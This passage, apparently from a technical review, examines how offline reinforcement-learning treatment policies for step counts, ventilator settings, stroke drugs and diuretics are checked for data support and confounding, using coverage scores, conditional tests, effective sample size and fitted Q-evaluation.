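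A cubic spline with two interior knots is too smooth to follow those ends. The least-squares fit of such a spline to the bell curve's LQD curve converts to a distribution with a mean of about 11,150 steps. The gap between its 33rd and 67th percentiles is about 3,600 steps, compared with 1,760 for the original. The conversion alone would therefore make the policy appear to recommend more steps and more variation between days.

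The published recommendations look rather like this, with averages near 10,000 and wider gaps between percentiles. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because real step counts aren't bell-shaped and Lin and colleagues may have used a different range or another way of converting the curves. They could check by fitting the same splines to the recorded curves and converting those back to steps. If the recorded behaviour also averaged near 10,000 after this conversion, part of the recommended increase would be an artefact of the transformation.

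The boxplot would not reveal such an artefact. In the example, the fitted spline lies close to the recorded LQD curve and would pass. But the conversion rescales the curve so that the distribution fills the range, which is equivalent to raising the whole LQD curve by about 0.7, so the boxplot would have tested a different curve from the one people are told to follow. The analyst can avoid this by first converting each recommendation to a distribution and calculating the LQD curve from that.

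Finally, the check uses the states from which the algorithm learned the policy. Lin and colleagues split the data into equal training and validation sets to choose the smoothness penalty, but the boxplot covers all decision times. New participants may have states outside the recorded range, and a linear policy extrapolates without limit. If an increase in BMI from 25 to 35 raises part of the recommended curve by 0.3, an increase from 25 to 55 raises it by 0.9, which multiplies the slope of the quantile function there by about 2.5 before rescaling. The boxplot also can't cover the states participants would reach by following the policy.

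### A stratified check in quantile space

Lin and colleagues' subgroup plots come closer to a suitable check. They show the recommended and recorded quantile curves together, in steps, for each category of glucose, BMI, blood pressure, age and sex, so a reader can see whether the recommended curves lie among the recorded ones. But each plot separates people by only one variable, so the obese group still mixes 30-year-olds with 75-year-olds. The formal tests on these plots also compare only means.

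Separating people by all five variables at once isn't feasible with this dataset. Lin and colleagues' categories give $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 216$ combinations, more than the number of participants. An analyst could instead find a separate comparison group for each recommendation:

1. Set aside some participants, with all their periods, and learn the policy from the others. Then calculate recommendations for the people set aside and convert them to quantile functions.
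2. For each recommendation, find the training participants with the most similar states. Doctors or physiologists should help decide how much a difference in BMI counts compared with one in age.
3. Calculate the Wasserstein distance from the recommended quantile function to each of these participants' recorded ones. Count the people, not the periods, within a chosen distance, such as 1,000 steps.
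4. Look separately at the quietest and busiest days, since the average distance can hide a large change on a few days.
5. Apply the same procedure to the recorded curves of the people set aside, to see how often ordinary behaviour appears to lack precedent.

The last step is necessary because small comparison groups produce many false alarms. With ten similar people, a new curve from the same population has an 18% chance of lying outside their range at any given percentile. A larger group lowers that chance but includes less similar people. With 205 participants, the analyst may well find that some recommendations have too few precedents to judge, which the pooled boxplot can't show.

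The analyst should then report the number of close precedents for each type of person, particularly for the obese and high-glucose groups, where the policy prescribes the largest changes. For later periods, the analyst could count precedents for the states that a model predicts people would reach by following the policy, though these predictions are least reliable where precedents are scarce.

### From records to trials

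Lin and colleagues list the limited sample and the observational data among their study's limitations. They call for much larger intervention trials to study causation and to fit more complex policies, and suggest including other personal characteristics and health measurements. Even a recommendation with many precedents might not bring the estimated benefit if, for example, people in the records walked more because they were already healthier.

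A trial would also show how much of the prescription people can follow. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on a randomised trial with 7,711 participants in the final analysis, who averaged about 5,600 steps a day beforehand. In the first month, participants who received nudges chosen by reinforcement learning increased their daily average by 676 steps, compared with 390 in the control group. The difference between the groups shrank from about 290 steps to 200 in the second month. The trial tested a different intervention, but its effects were far smaller than the 2,000 to 5,000 extra steps a day that the All of Us policy recommends to obese participants. People who made only part of that change would have a different distribution of daily steps from the one prescribed, so the estimated benefit of the full prescription would not apply to them.

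## A study of ventilator settings that compared plots with a likelihood score

Suppose clinicians ventilate 100 patients with healthy lungs and 100 with injured lungs. They set the *tidal volume*, the amount of air in each breath, to 8 ml per kilogram of body weight for healthy lungs and 6 ml/kg for injured ones, which large breaths can damage further. A learned policy swaps the two volumes. The histograms of recorded and recommended volumes are then identical, with 100 patients at 6 ml/kg and 100 at 8, so the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them are zero. But clinicians never gave either group the volume the policy recommends for it, so all 200 recommendations lack support.

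The histograms match because pooling averages over states. If $p(s)$ is the share of patients in state $s$, the pooled shares of dose $a$ are

$$\pi(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,\beta(a \mid s).$$

These sums can be equal even if every term differs. However, a dose missing from the pooled records is also missing from the records of every state. A marginal comparison can therefore show that a recommendation lacks support, but not that it has support.

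Plotting each setting separately can also hide unusual combinations. Suppose half the patients get 6 ml/kg at 20 breaths a minute and the other half get 8 ml/kg at 15, so everyone receives 120 ml/kg a minute. A policy could give half the patients 6 ml/kg at 15 breaths a minute and the rest 8 ml/kg at 20. The histograms for volume and rate would stay the same, but half the patients would get a quarter less air and the others a third more.

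### What DeepVent's histograms were meant to show

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) plotted pooled histograms for DeepVent, a policy they trained with CQL on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, DeepVent chooses one of seven levels for each of three settings: tidal volume, the share of oxygen in the air, and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath.

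The plots compared DeepVent with the physicians and with a policy from DDQN, a standard algorithm with no special protection against overrating unfamiliar actions. DeepVent mostly recommended tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg and a PEEP of at most 5 cmH₂O. DDQN often recommended more than 15 ml/kg, which physicians rarely used and which earlier research had linked to lung injury and death.

Kondrup and colleagues meant the plots to show that DeepVent keeps to ranges considered safe in clinical studies. Pooled histograms work for this because 15 ml/kg is a worrying dose for almost any patient. But Kondrup and colleagues also concluded that DeepVent picks actions a physician would agree with, and supporting that conclusion requires comparing DeepVent's choice with the physician's for the same patient. The policy that swaps doses stays within the usual range of 4 to 8 ml/kg, yet the physicians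 would disagree with all of its recommendations.

Kondrup and colleagues also ran a test they called "out-of-distribution" on the roughly 25% of patients who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. DeepVent's histograms looked much the same for these patients, which the researchers took as a sign of safety. However, the test covered unusual patients, who may need unusual settings, rather than unsupported actions.

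Fitted Q-evaluation gave DeepVent a value of 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the physicians, on a scale with a maximum of 1. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested DeepVent's method on 98 digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients' hearts and lungs. Fitted Q-evaluation again scored it higher than the clinicians, by 0.79 to 0.46. But the method met the limits on blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure for 34 of the twins (34.69%), compared with 43 (43.88%) for the clinicians.

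The twins are models too, so results on them don't establish how real patients would respond. Still, the policy looks better than the clinicians in one evaluation but not in the other. The policy that Yu, Liu and colleagues developed did best in both, though its lead over the clinicians was only about four twins. They too used pooled histograms to judge how closely their policy follows clinical practice.

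In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a partly conditional comparison by drawing separate histograms for patients with low, medium and high organ failure scores. In all three groups, their policy recommended low PEEP and high tidal volumes more often than physicians chose them. But each group still mixes patients with healthy lungs and patients with injured lungs, because the score also covers other organs. If both kinds of patient fell into the same group, the histograms would again not show the swapped doses.

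### The IntelliLung study

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *IntelliLung* that plots like DeepVent's ignore how each setting depends on the patient's state and the other settings. They propose a *policy coverage score* instead. Their data come from three public intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID. The data cover 12,572 patients and 1,252,505 hours of ventilation in the United States and Europe.

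Each hour, the policy chooses six settings: tidal volume, PEEP, the share of oxygen, the breathing rate, the driving pressure that pushes air in, and whether the ventilator controls volume or pressure. The state has 26 variables, including blood gases, blood pressure and the patient's current tidal volume.

The reward for each hour starts with a score between 0 and 1, which depends on how many of seven measurements are in a safe range. It then subtracts 1 for another hour on the ventilator and adds a bonus that grows with the number of ventilator-free days. The estimated totals are negative, and higher is better.

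Yousuf and colleagues trained three policies. The IQL and EDAC policies choose exact values for the continuous settings. The CQL policy chooses a range for each setting, such as a tidal volume of 6 to 7 ml/kg. Clinicians defined the ranges, which allow 26,880 combinations. Yousuf and colleagues let the policy choose only from the 1,870 combinations (about 7%) that occur in the records.

This restriction removes dangerous combinations, such as a very low tidal volume with very little oxygen. It also matters because the CQL policy's value model adds up a value for each setting, so for a given patient it can't represent two choices that are each acceptable but harmful together. If no clinician used such a combination, the restriction removes it and avoids the problem.

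However, the restriction is also marginal, meaning that it does not depend on the patient's condition. If one patient received a combination for one hour, the policy can recommend it for any patient. Both doses in the example of the healthy and injured lungs occur in the records, so the restriction would allow the policy to swap them.

To calculate the coverage score, Yousuf and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They chose its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded pairs of states and actions as likely as possible:

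$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in D} -\log p_\theta(s,a).$$

The score of a policy is the average log-likelihood the trained network gives to the recorded states paired with the policy's recommendations:

$$d^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(s, \pi(s))\big].$$

A higher score should mean that the recommendations resemble the records more closely. Yousuf and colleagues also used the score to choose among versions of each policy saved during training. They kept the 10% of versions with the best coverage, then chose the one with the highest value, as estimated by a variant of fitted Q-evaluation.

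| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not reported |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Learned policies with higher estimated values have worse coverage. EDAC's estimated improvement over the clinicians is three times IQL's. EDAC may have found better treatments that clinicians seldom use, or the value model's estimates may be too high for unfamiliar settings, and neither column shows which. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians would be most likely to adopt the IQL policy.

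The selection rule has the advantage of excluding versions with much worse coverage than the others, however high their estimated value. But the cut-off is relative, so the rule always selects a version, even if all of them are poorly supported. For example, the EDAC version that scored −38.13 was in EDAC's best tenth.

### Similar histograms, different scores

Yousuf and colleagues found that the tidal-volume histograms of the clinicians and the learned policies looked similar, but the coverage scores for tidal volume were −11.77 for IQL and −167.77 for EDAC. They also scored four other settings.

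| Setting | IQL | CQL | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | −11.77 | −70.74 | −167.77 |
| Breathing rate | 4.37 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| PEEP | 3.00 | −29.89 | −8.76 |
| Share of oxygen | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Driving pressure | 3.74 | −18.04 | −4.99 |

EDAC's poor coverage comes almost entirely from tidal volume. EDAC's overall score of −38.13 is close to the average of its scores for the five settings (−35.1) and far from their sum (−175.3), so the overall score seems to be some kind of average over settings. Averaging can make one badly supported setting look less serious when the others are ordinary, even though a patient receives all of them at once.

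The gap between EDAC and IQL is good evidence that similar histograms can hide large differences. It is less clear that IQL's tidal volumes are unusual, because the autoencoder might reproduce tidal volumes poorly even when clinicians chose them. In that case the recorded settings would also score around −11.77, but Yousuf and colleagues don't report the score for those settings.

Tidal volume could also score low because the state includes the volume the patient is currently receiving, which is normally close to the setting when the ventilator controls volume. If clinicians rarely change the setting from one hour to the next, the autoencoder will learn that the two numbers are usually close. A policy that moves a patient from 8 to 6 ml/kg will then score badly, even if many similar patients were already on 6. The score would correctly indicate that the records contain few changes of this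 kind, but it wouldn't mean that the new setting is rare.

### What the autoencoder measures

The formula suggests that $p_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability density of a state and an action occurring together. The code that Yousuf and colleagues published does something different. Their network receives the state and all the settings as input, and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each continuous variable. The log-likelihood of a setting $a$ is then

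$$-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big),$$

where both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on $a$ itself. The score therefore measures how well the network can reproduce a setting it has already seen.

A network that copied every input perfectly would give the swapped tidal volumes an excellent score. Autoencoders usually avoid this by forcing the input through a narrow layer that can represent only common patterns. With a single number in that layer, the network might learn just two patterns, "healthy lungs, 8 ml/kg" and "injured lungs, 6 ml/kg". Given healthy lungs and 6 ml/kg, it could not reproduce both correctly. But it might reproduce the tidal volume and get the lungs wrong, so a score for tidal volume alone would not reveal the mismatch.

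The size of the score is also hard to interpret. If the reconstruction is off by 1 ml/kg, the log-likelihood is −2.2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 ml/kg and −48.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 ml/kg. In the autoencoder, $\sigma$ mostly shows how precisely the network copies its input, whereas in a model that predicts the setting from the state, it would show how much clinicians vary in how they treat similar patients. The score also shifts with the units, and zero has no special meaning because a log-density can be positive.

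An average can also hide a few extreme recommendations. A score of −11.77 could mean that most tidal volumes are moderately unusual, or that 99 out of 100 score 4 and the last scores −1,573. The whole policy needs attention in the first case, but a simple rule that blocks the worst recommendations might be enough in the second.

The most useful addition would be a score for the clinicians' own actions. Yousuf and colleagues set aside 20% of the patients for testing, so they could have calculated it from those patients' recorded settings. With a true joint density, $\log p(s,a) = \log p(s) + \log \beta(a \mid s)$. The first term is the same for the policy and the clinicians, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

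$$d^\pi - d^\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \beta(\pi(s) \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \beta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The difference would show whether the recommendations are more or less typical than the clinicians' choices in the same states. This cancellation is only approximate for the IntelliLung score because an autoencoder doesn't estimate a true density, but the comparison would still give the scores a reference point.

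The clinicians' average score is a poor threshold, though, because clinicians sometimes choose rare settings, and a policy that always picked the most common one would beat that average. A better threshold is the score that only 1% of the clinicians' held-out actions fall below. If 30% of a policy's recommendations fell below it, the policy would clearly be departing from the clinicians' recorded behaviour.

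### Turning dose ranges back into exact doses

A ventilator must be set to an exact number, so someone has to convert a recommended range into one. To measure the effect of this step, Yousuf and colleagues took the IQL policy's exact settings, sorted them into the clinicians' ranges, and turned each range back into a number in four ways.

| Conversion | Coverage score |
|---|---|
| None (original IQL settings) | −0.38 |
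| Most common value in the range | −35.99 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| Average value in the range | −618.84 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | −2,452.91 |

Clinicians' preference for particular values probably explains much of the drop. In the eICU records that Liu and colleagues used, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of PEEP were all 5.0 cmH₂O. The IntelliLung range that contains this value runs from 4 to 8. Random values from that range average 6 and are almost never exactly 5, so a network trained on records full of fives gives them a low likelihood.

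The difference between a PEEP of 5 and 5.7 is unlikely to matter much to a patient. Yet even the mildest conversion lowered IQL's coverage to about the level of EDAC's, so the score may not separate harmless rounding from a real change in treatment. Clinicians who received a range would probably choose a familiar value from it, so the bottom row of the table exaggerates what would happen in practice. Yousuf and colleagues worry instead that showing clinicians a range could steer them towards a poor choice within it.

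The conversion also affects the comparison between the three policies. The CQL policy recommends ranges, which Yousuf and colleagues converted to the most common values before scoring it. After the same conversion, IQL scores −35.99, below CQL's −28.53. CQL's low score may therefore come largely from the ranges rather than its choice of treatments.

Even if the rounding is harmless to patients, it can make an evaluation useless. When Yousuf and colleagues applied fitted Q-evaluation to the converted settings, it greatly overestimated values or failed to converge for every conversion except the one that used the most common value.

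Yousuf and colleagues published a revised version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, in March 2026. According to a summary by Paper Notes, it measures coverage with a fitted model of the behaviour policy. The most common value now scores −0.62, and a random value from the range scores −1.26. The order is unchanged, but the gap has shrunk from more than 2,400 to 0.64. The training settings also changed, so the new score may not account for the whole difference. Still, the autoencoder seems to be much of the reason the first version's numbers were so large.

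### Checks that take the patient's state into account

A fitted behaviour policy $\hat\beta(a \mid s)$ predicts the clinicians' choice from the state without seeing the action it has to score, so it can't simply copy that action. With several settings, the analyst can multiply a series of predictions:

$$\hat\beta(a \mid s) = \hat\beta(a_1 \mid s)\,\hat\beta(a_2 \mid s, a_1)\cdots\hat\beta(a_6 \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_5).$$

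Each factor is conditioned on the earlier settings, so an unusual combination gets a low probability even if each setting is common by itself. An accurate model would give the swapped tidal volumes a probability of zero.

The model has to be accurate about rare actions, which are the ones that matter for support. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* describes choosing a nearest-neighbours model for both its discrimination and its calibration, then tuning it by discrimination alone. Discrimination is how well a model ranks the actions clinicians took above those they didn't. Calibration is whether actions with a predicted probability of 2% occur 2% of the time. If a model doubled all its small probabilities, the ranking might not change, but many rare actions could move above a threshold.

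Matsson and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy and build support into the new policy by letting it consider only a limited number of treatments. They vary that number to control the overlap. Liu and colleagues' ventilator policy also excludes actions that physicians were unlikely to take, with a threshold of 0.05.

A nearest-neighbour search can also count precedents directly, as it would for the step-count policy. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) uses matching to evaluate ventilator policies. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo) uses nearest neighbours to build a patient simulator. An advantage of matching for a support check is that clinicians can inspect the matched patients and judge whether they are similar.

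Close matches are scarce, though, with 26 state variables. Suppose one record in five is close enough on any given variable, and the variables are independent. Matching on ten variables then leaves $0.2^{10}$ of the records, or about 0.1 hours out of the 1.25 million in the IntelliLung data. Real variables are correlated, so more records would remain.

Missing data can also create false matches. In Liu and colleagues' study, 66% of the eICU patients had gaps in their records, and for these patients a median of 87% of the data was filled in. Two patients might look alike only because the same method filled their gaps. The same problem affects a fitted behaviour policy.

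*Conditional two-sample tests* check a stricter hypothesis, that the recommended and recorded actions have the same distribution in every state:

$$H_0:\ \pi(\cdot \mid s) = \beta(\cdot \mid s) \quad \text{for almost every } s.$$

The test in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) suits this situation well because it is designed for records with two responses for the same covariates. Here, the covariates are the patient's state, and the responses are the clinician's setting and the policy's. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) shows how to turn the problem into a test of conditional independence. The analyst pools the settings, labels each with its source, and tests whether the setting depends on the label once the state is known.

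For states with many variables, *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that trains one generative model on each sample. Each model generates responses for the other sample's covariates, and the test compares these with the real responses in that sample. The test doesn't need to find close neighbours, and it performed well in the paper's simulations with many covariates.

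With enough data, such tests should detect the swapped doses. But they would also reject $H_0$ for a policy that always chose a treatment given by half the clinicians, because the policy lacks the variation in the clinicians' choices. Rejecting $H_0$ is therefore weak evidence that a policy lacks support in the data.

Measuring the size of the difference is more informative. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) develops confidence intervals for a quantity that corresponds to the average *total variation distance* between the two conditional distributions. For a policy that recommends a single action $\pi(s)$ from a list of options, this distance in state $s$ is

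$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\big| = 1 - \beta(\pi(s) \mid s).$$

The distance is 0.5 if half the clinicians choose the recommended treatment and 1 if none do. But when clinicians' doses vary continuously, the distance is always 1 unless the analyst groups the doses or allows a tolerance around them.

*Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) offers a test that rejects only if the difference exceeds a threshold the analyst chose in advance. This is helpful because an ordinary test would pick up trivial differences in more than a million hours of data. But those hours come from 12,572 patients, about 100 hours each, so the analyst should sample one hour per patient or use a method that allows for repeated measurements.

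IntelliLung's developers are also studying how well the settings staff choose in practice match the system's recommendations for the same patients. Clinical Trials Finder's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* describes this observational study of 530 patients, which began in May 2025. BiotechHunter lists its completion date as 31 December 2027. The study can identify patients for whom staff and the system disagree, but it can't show how those patients would have done on the recommended settings.

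## A stroke registry audit and other clinical studies: when support is not enough

The estimated benefit of a recommended treatment can be wrong even when clinicians have given it to thousands of similar patients. Patients who received the treatment may have been healthier or sicker than patients who did not, in ways the analysis did not account for. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee, a researcher at the medical AI company JLK, traces how this produced an apparent benefit in a large stroke registry.

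### The registry and the policies

The registry covers 20 large South Korean hospitals. Rhee used the records of 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. The policy chooses among six drug treatments, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants prevent clots in different ways, and statins lower cholesterol. The physicians' choices at discharge were very uneven.

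| Treatment at discharge | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Two antiplatelet drugs | 58.9% |
| Anticoagulant and statin | 16.2% |
| Antiplatelet drug and statin | 15.1% |
| None of these | 5.6% |
| Anticoagulant alone | 2.5% |
| One antiplatelet drug alone | 1.7% |

The reward depends mainly on the patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard version divides this score by 6 and reverses its sign, then adds a penalty for death and a bonus for a near-complete recovery. An improvement of 0.01 in a policy's value therefore corresponds to roughly 0.06 points on the disability scale. Rhee treats one point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

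The audit first compared five families of algorithms on a larger set of patients from the same registry: CQL, BCQ, IQL, plain imitation of the physicians, and the Decision Transformer, which treats decisions as a sequence to predict. None clearly improved on the physicians, and IQL did slightly worse. Rhee then used CQL to test different rewards on the 44,894 patients.

### An effective sample size of 94

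The ESS of 93.6 patients mentioned earlier was 0.21% of the total, and the audit required at least 10%. Rhee concluded that reweighting was unusable and that fitted Q-evaluation was the least problematic method left. Reading the policy's value directly from the CQL-trained model would have been worse. In about 450 training runs, the improvements estimated this way were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

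The policy agreed with physicians for 62.1% of patients in the acute phase and 71.3% at discharge, so the low ESS does not mean that physicians rarely did what the policy recommends. The ESS was low because some patients had enormous weights, the largest of which was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. Each weight is the product of only two ratios, so the estimated behaviour policy must have given a probability of about one in 30 million or less to at least one treatment that the patient with the largest weight received. A registry of this size cannot support such a precise estimate.

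Rhee attributes the low ESS mainly to the policy's frequent use of anticoagulants alone, which physicians rarely prescribed. But a treatment that physicians chose with a probability of 2.5% gives a ratio of only 40, or 1,600 over two decisions. If the reported ESS and the largest weight come from the same calculation, Kish's formula implies an average weight of at least 200 billion. The average should be close to 1, so the weights would clearly be wrong, and a poor model of the physicians' behaviour may have lowered the ESS more than a lack of precedents did. An ESS of 0.21% is a good reason not to trust the reweighted estimate, but it doesn't measure how many of the recommendations lack support.

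### How the apparent benefit disappeared

With the standard reward, the policy scored slightly higher than the physicians under fitted Q-evaluation, by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got much worse in the first 72 hours raised the difference to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which many studies would have reported as a success.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 measurements that didn't include the treatments under study. It explained 70% of the variation between patients. Subtracting its prediction from the actual outcome gives a reward for doing better than expected. A similar model predicted early deterioration. After both adjustments, the estimated improvement was 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

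| Reward | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Three-month outcome adjusted, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Three-month outcome adjusted, penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
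| One-year outcome adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

In the fourth row, the policy looks worse than the physicians, so whether it looks better or worse than them depends on the reward. Zhao argues that if small changes to a reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with how they specified the reward rather than a winning policy.

The p-values are less exact than they look because they are based on 15 estimates that share most of their data. The estimates come from splitting the patients into five groups in three different ways. Some of the intervals also overlap considerably. The fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033, for example, could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when Rhee combines the comparisons with and without the adjustment of the three-month outcome. On average, the adjustment lowered the estimate by 0.0101 (p = 0.001).

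### Reward-embedded confounding

*Confounding* occurs when something affects both which treatment people receive and how they do afterwards. Rhee uses the term *reward-embedded confounding* for cases in which the reward itself reflects differences in how sick patients were before treatment, so that those differences look like a treatment effect in the evaluation.

Suppose 1,000 patients have mild strokes and 1,000 have severe ones. Their average disability scores will be 1 and 4, and neither of two drugs, A and B, makes any difference. Physicians give drug A to 800 of the mild cases and 200 of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. The average score is then

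$$\frac{800 \times 1 + 200 \times 4}{1{,}000} = 1.6$$

for drug A and 3.4 for drug B. A value model that can't separate mild from severe strokes will predict an average of 1.6 if everyone gets drug A, compared with 2.5 under current practice. The recommendation has good support, because one in five severe cases did receive drug A. But the improvement of 0.9 points comes entirely from the mild cases. If the analyst subtracts each patient's expected score, 1 or 4, both drugs score zero and the benefit disappears.

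A value model that fully accounted for severity would have found no benefit in the first place. In general, let $f(x_0)$ be the outcome predicted from a patient's condition $x_0$ before treatment. Neither policy can change $x_0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - f(x_0)] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[r - f(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[r].$$

For a given policy, a perfect evaluation would therefore return the same improvement with or without the adjustment. If the estimate changes, the evaluation did not fully separate prognosis from treatment. In the stroke study, this may be because the policy's state has only 421 variables, while the prognosis model used 743. The value model may also have fitted the effect of severity poorly. Rhee calls the adjustment a diagnostic stress test and does not present the adjusted figure as the true effect.

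Other changes may have contributed to the fall. The adjusted three-month reward leaves out the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. CQL also seems to have learned a different policy with this reward, since the ESS rose to 2.5%. At one year, the improvement disappeared completely. That comparison is cleaner because the two final rewards differ only in whether the average score or each patient's predicted score is subtracted.

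Rhee also calculated an *E-value*, a common measure of how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The improvement of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong factor could explain it. Rhee argues that the E-value misses confounding carried by the reward. The audit's formula is another reason for caution, because it uses the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. Counting all 15 estimates as independent raises the E-value from 18 to 302, even though a smaller standard error doesn't make the estimate less confounded.

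### Restricting the analysis to patients with good overlap

If poor overlap had caused the false signal, excluding the patients without close comparisons should have removed it. Rhee tested this in a separate analysis that used no reinforcement learning. One model predicted outcomes for patients who received a statin, and another predicted outcomes for patients who didn't. The estimated effect was the average difference between their predictions. Because 90% of patients received a statin, only 9,900 of 44,974 had an estimated probability of treatment between 10% and 90%.

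In the full cohort, adjusting for prognosis reduced the estimated effect by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Among the 9,900 patients with good overlap, it reduced the effect by 90%, to 0.0029. That implies an unadjusted effect of about 0.03 in this group, nearly as large as in the full cohort, so most of the misleading effect remained after restricting the analysis to these patients.

The adjustment could also have removed part of a real benefit. When Rhee added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes, the adjustment removed about a quarter of their size. A separate calculation gave an upper limit of 27%. Correcting for a loss of 27% would raise the policy's estimated improvement from 0.0033 to only 0.0045, or less than 0.03 points of disability.

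Disability may be a poor measure of drugs that mainly prevent the next stroke, so Rhee also looked at recurrence in 32,583 patients. None of the treatments significantly reduced further ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, those on anticoagulants had more recurrences of any kind, by one percentage point. Rhee warns against blaming the drugs, because the patients who received them had had more severe strokes and only 527 patients were available for comparison. The analysis adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but this may not have been enough.

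### A six-step checklist

Rhee turned the audit into a checklist for similar studies.

| Step | What to check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the trained model's own values if they are at least twice as high | Own values 5 to 131 times as high |
| 2 | ESS of at least 10% | Failed, at 0.21% |
| 3 | Sensitivity to hidden confounders (E-value) | 18.37 for the largest three-month estimate |
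| 4 | Remove prognosis from the reward | No clear benefit left |
| 5 | Compare with methods outside reinforcement learning | Statin effect shrank by 75% to 90% |
| 6 | Stability across subgroups | Mixed |

For the last step, the estimated statin effect was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. Rhee considers this a reason for a trial but not for treatment. An apparent difference between hospitals disappeared after the adjustment.

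Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, two on sepsis (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018; Choi and colleagues, 2024) and one on coronary artery disease (Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025). None reported fitted Q-evaluation. Two relied on weighted importance sampling and one on matching. According to the audit, none reported an ESS or an E-value, or removed prognosis from the reward. Their results may still be right, but readers can't rule out the problem found in the stroke data. The checklist's first step is also debatable, because fitted Q-evaluation did worse than reweighting in three of the four simulated tasks described earlier.

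Rhee acknowledges several limits. The data come from one registry of specialist hospitals that mostly follow guidelines, which leaves little room for improvement. Of the 421 variables in the state, 414 hardly change between the two decisions. Six of the other seven record the treatments, and the last, stroke severity after 24 hours, is missing for about 80% of patients. The problem is therefore close to a single decision, so simpler methods might be enough. Rhee derived the checklist from the same study that illustrates it, and nobody has tested it on other data.

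### Loop diuretics: many precedents, but coarse states

The retrospective study *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* handled support much more carefully. Its policy decides each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, to a hospital patient who needed extra oxygen on admission. The researchers developed the policy on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

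The researchers limited departures from the records in several ways. The algorithm excluded actions that clinicians were unlikely to take and avoided those with uncertain results. They also required an ESS of at least 10% when choosing between candidate policies. The policy left decisions to the clinicians where the choice seemed to make little difference to survival. Without this last rule, no candidate reached the required ESS.

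The final policy sorts patients into 60 states. It leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 of them and follows the majority in 22. In the remaining two states, it always recommends the drug, whereas clinicians gave it 34% and 35% of the time. Patients who passed through these two states had the especially large estimated gains mentioned earlier.

| | All test patients | Patients who passed through the two states |
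|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Mortality under clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| ESS | 3,168 | 550 |

One explanation is that clinicians give the drug too rarely. Patients in the two states were somewhat older and had mild kidney problems, which could make clinicians hesitate. The researchers point out that these patients also had high BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, and so may have had excess fluid and needed the drug.

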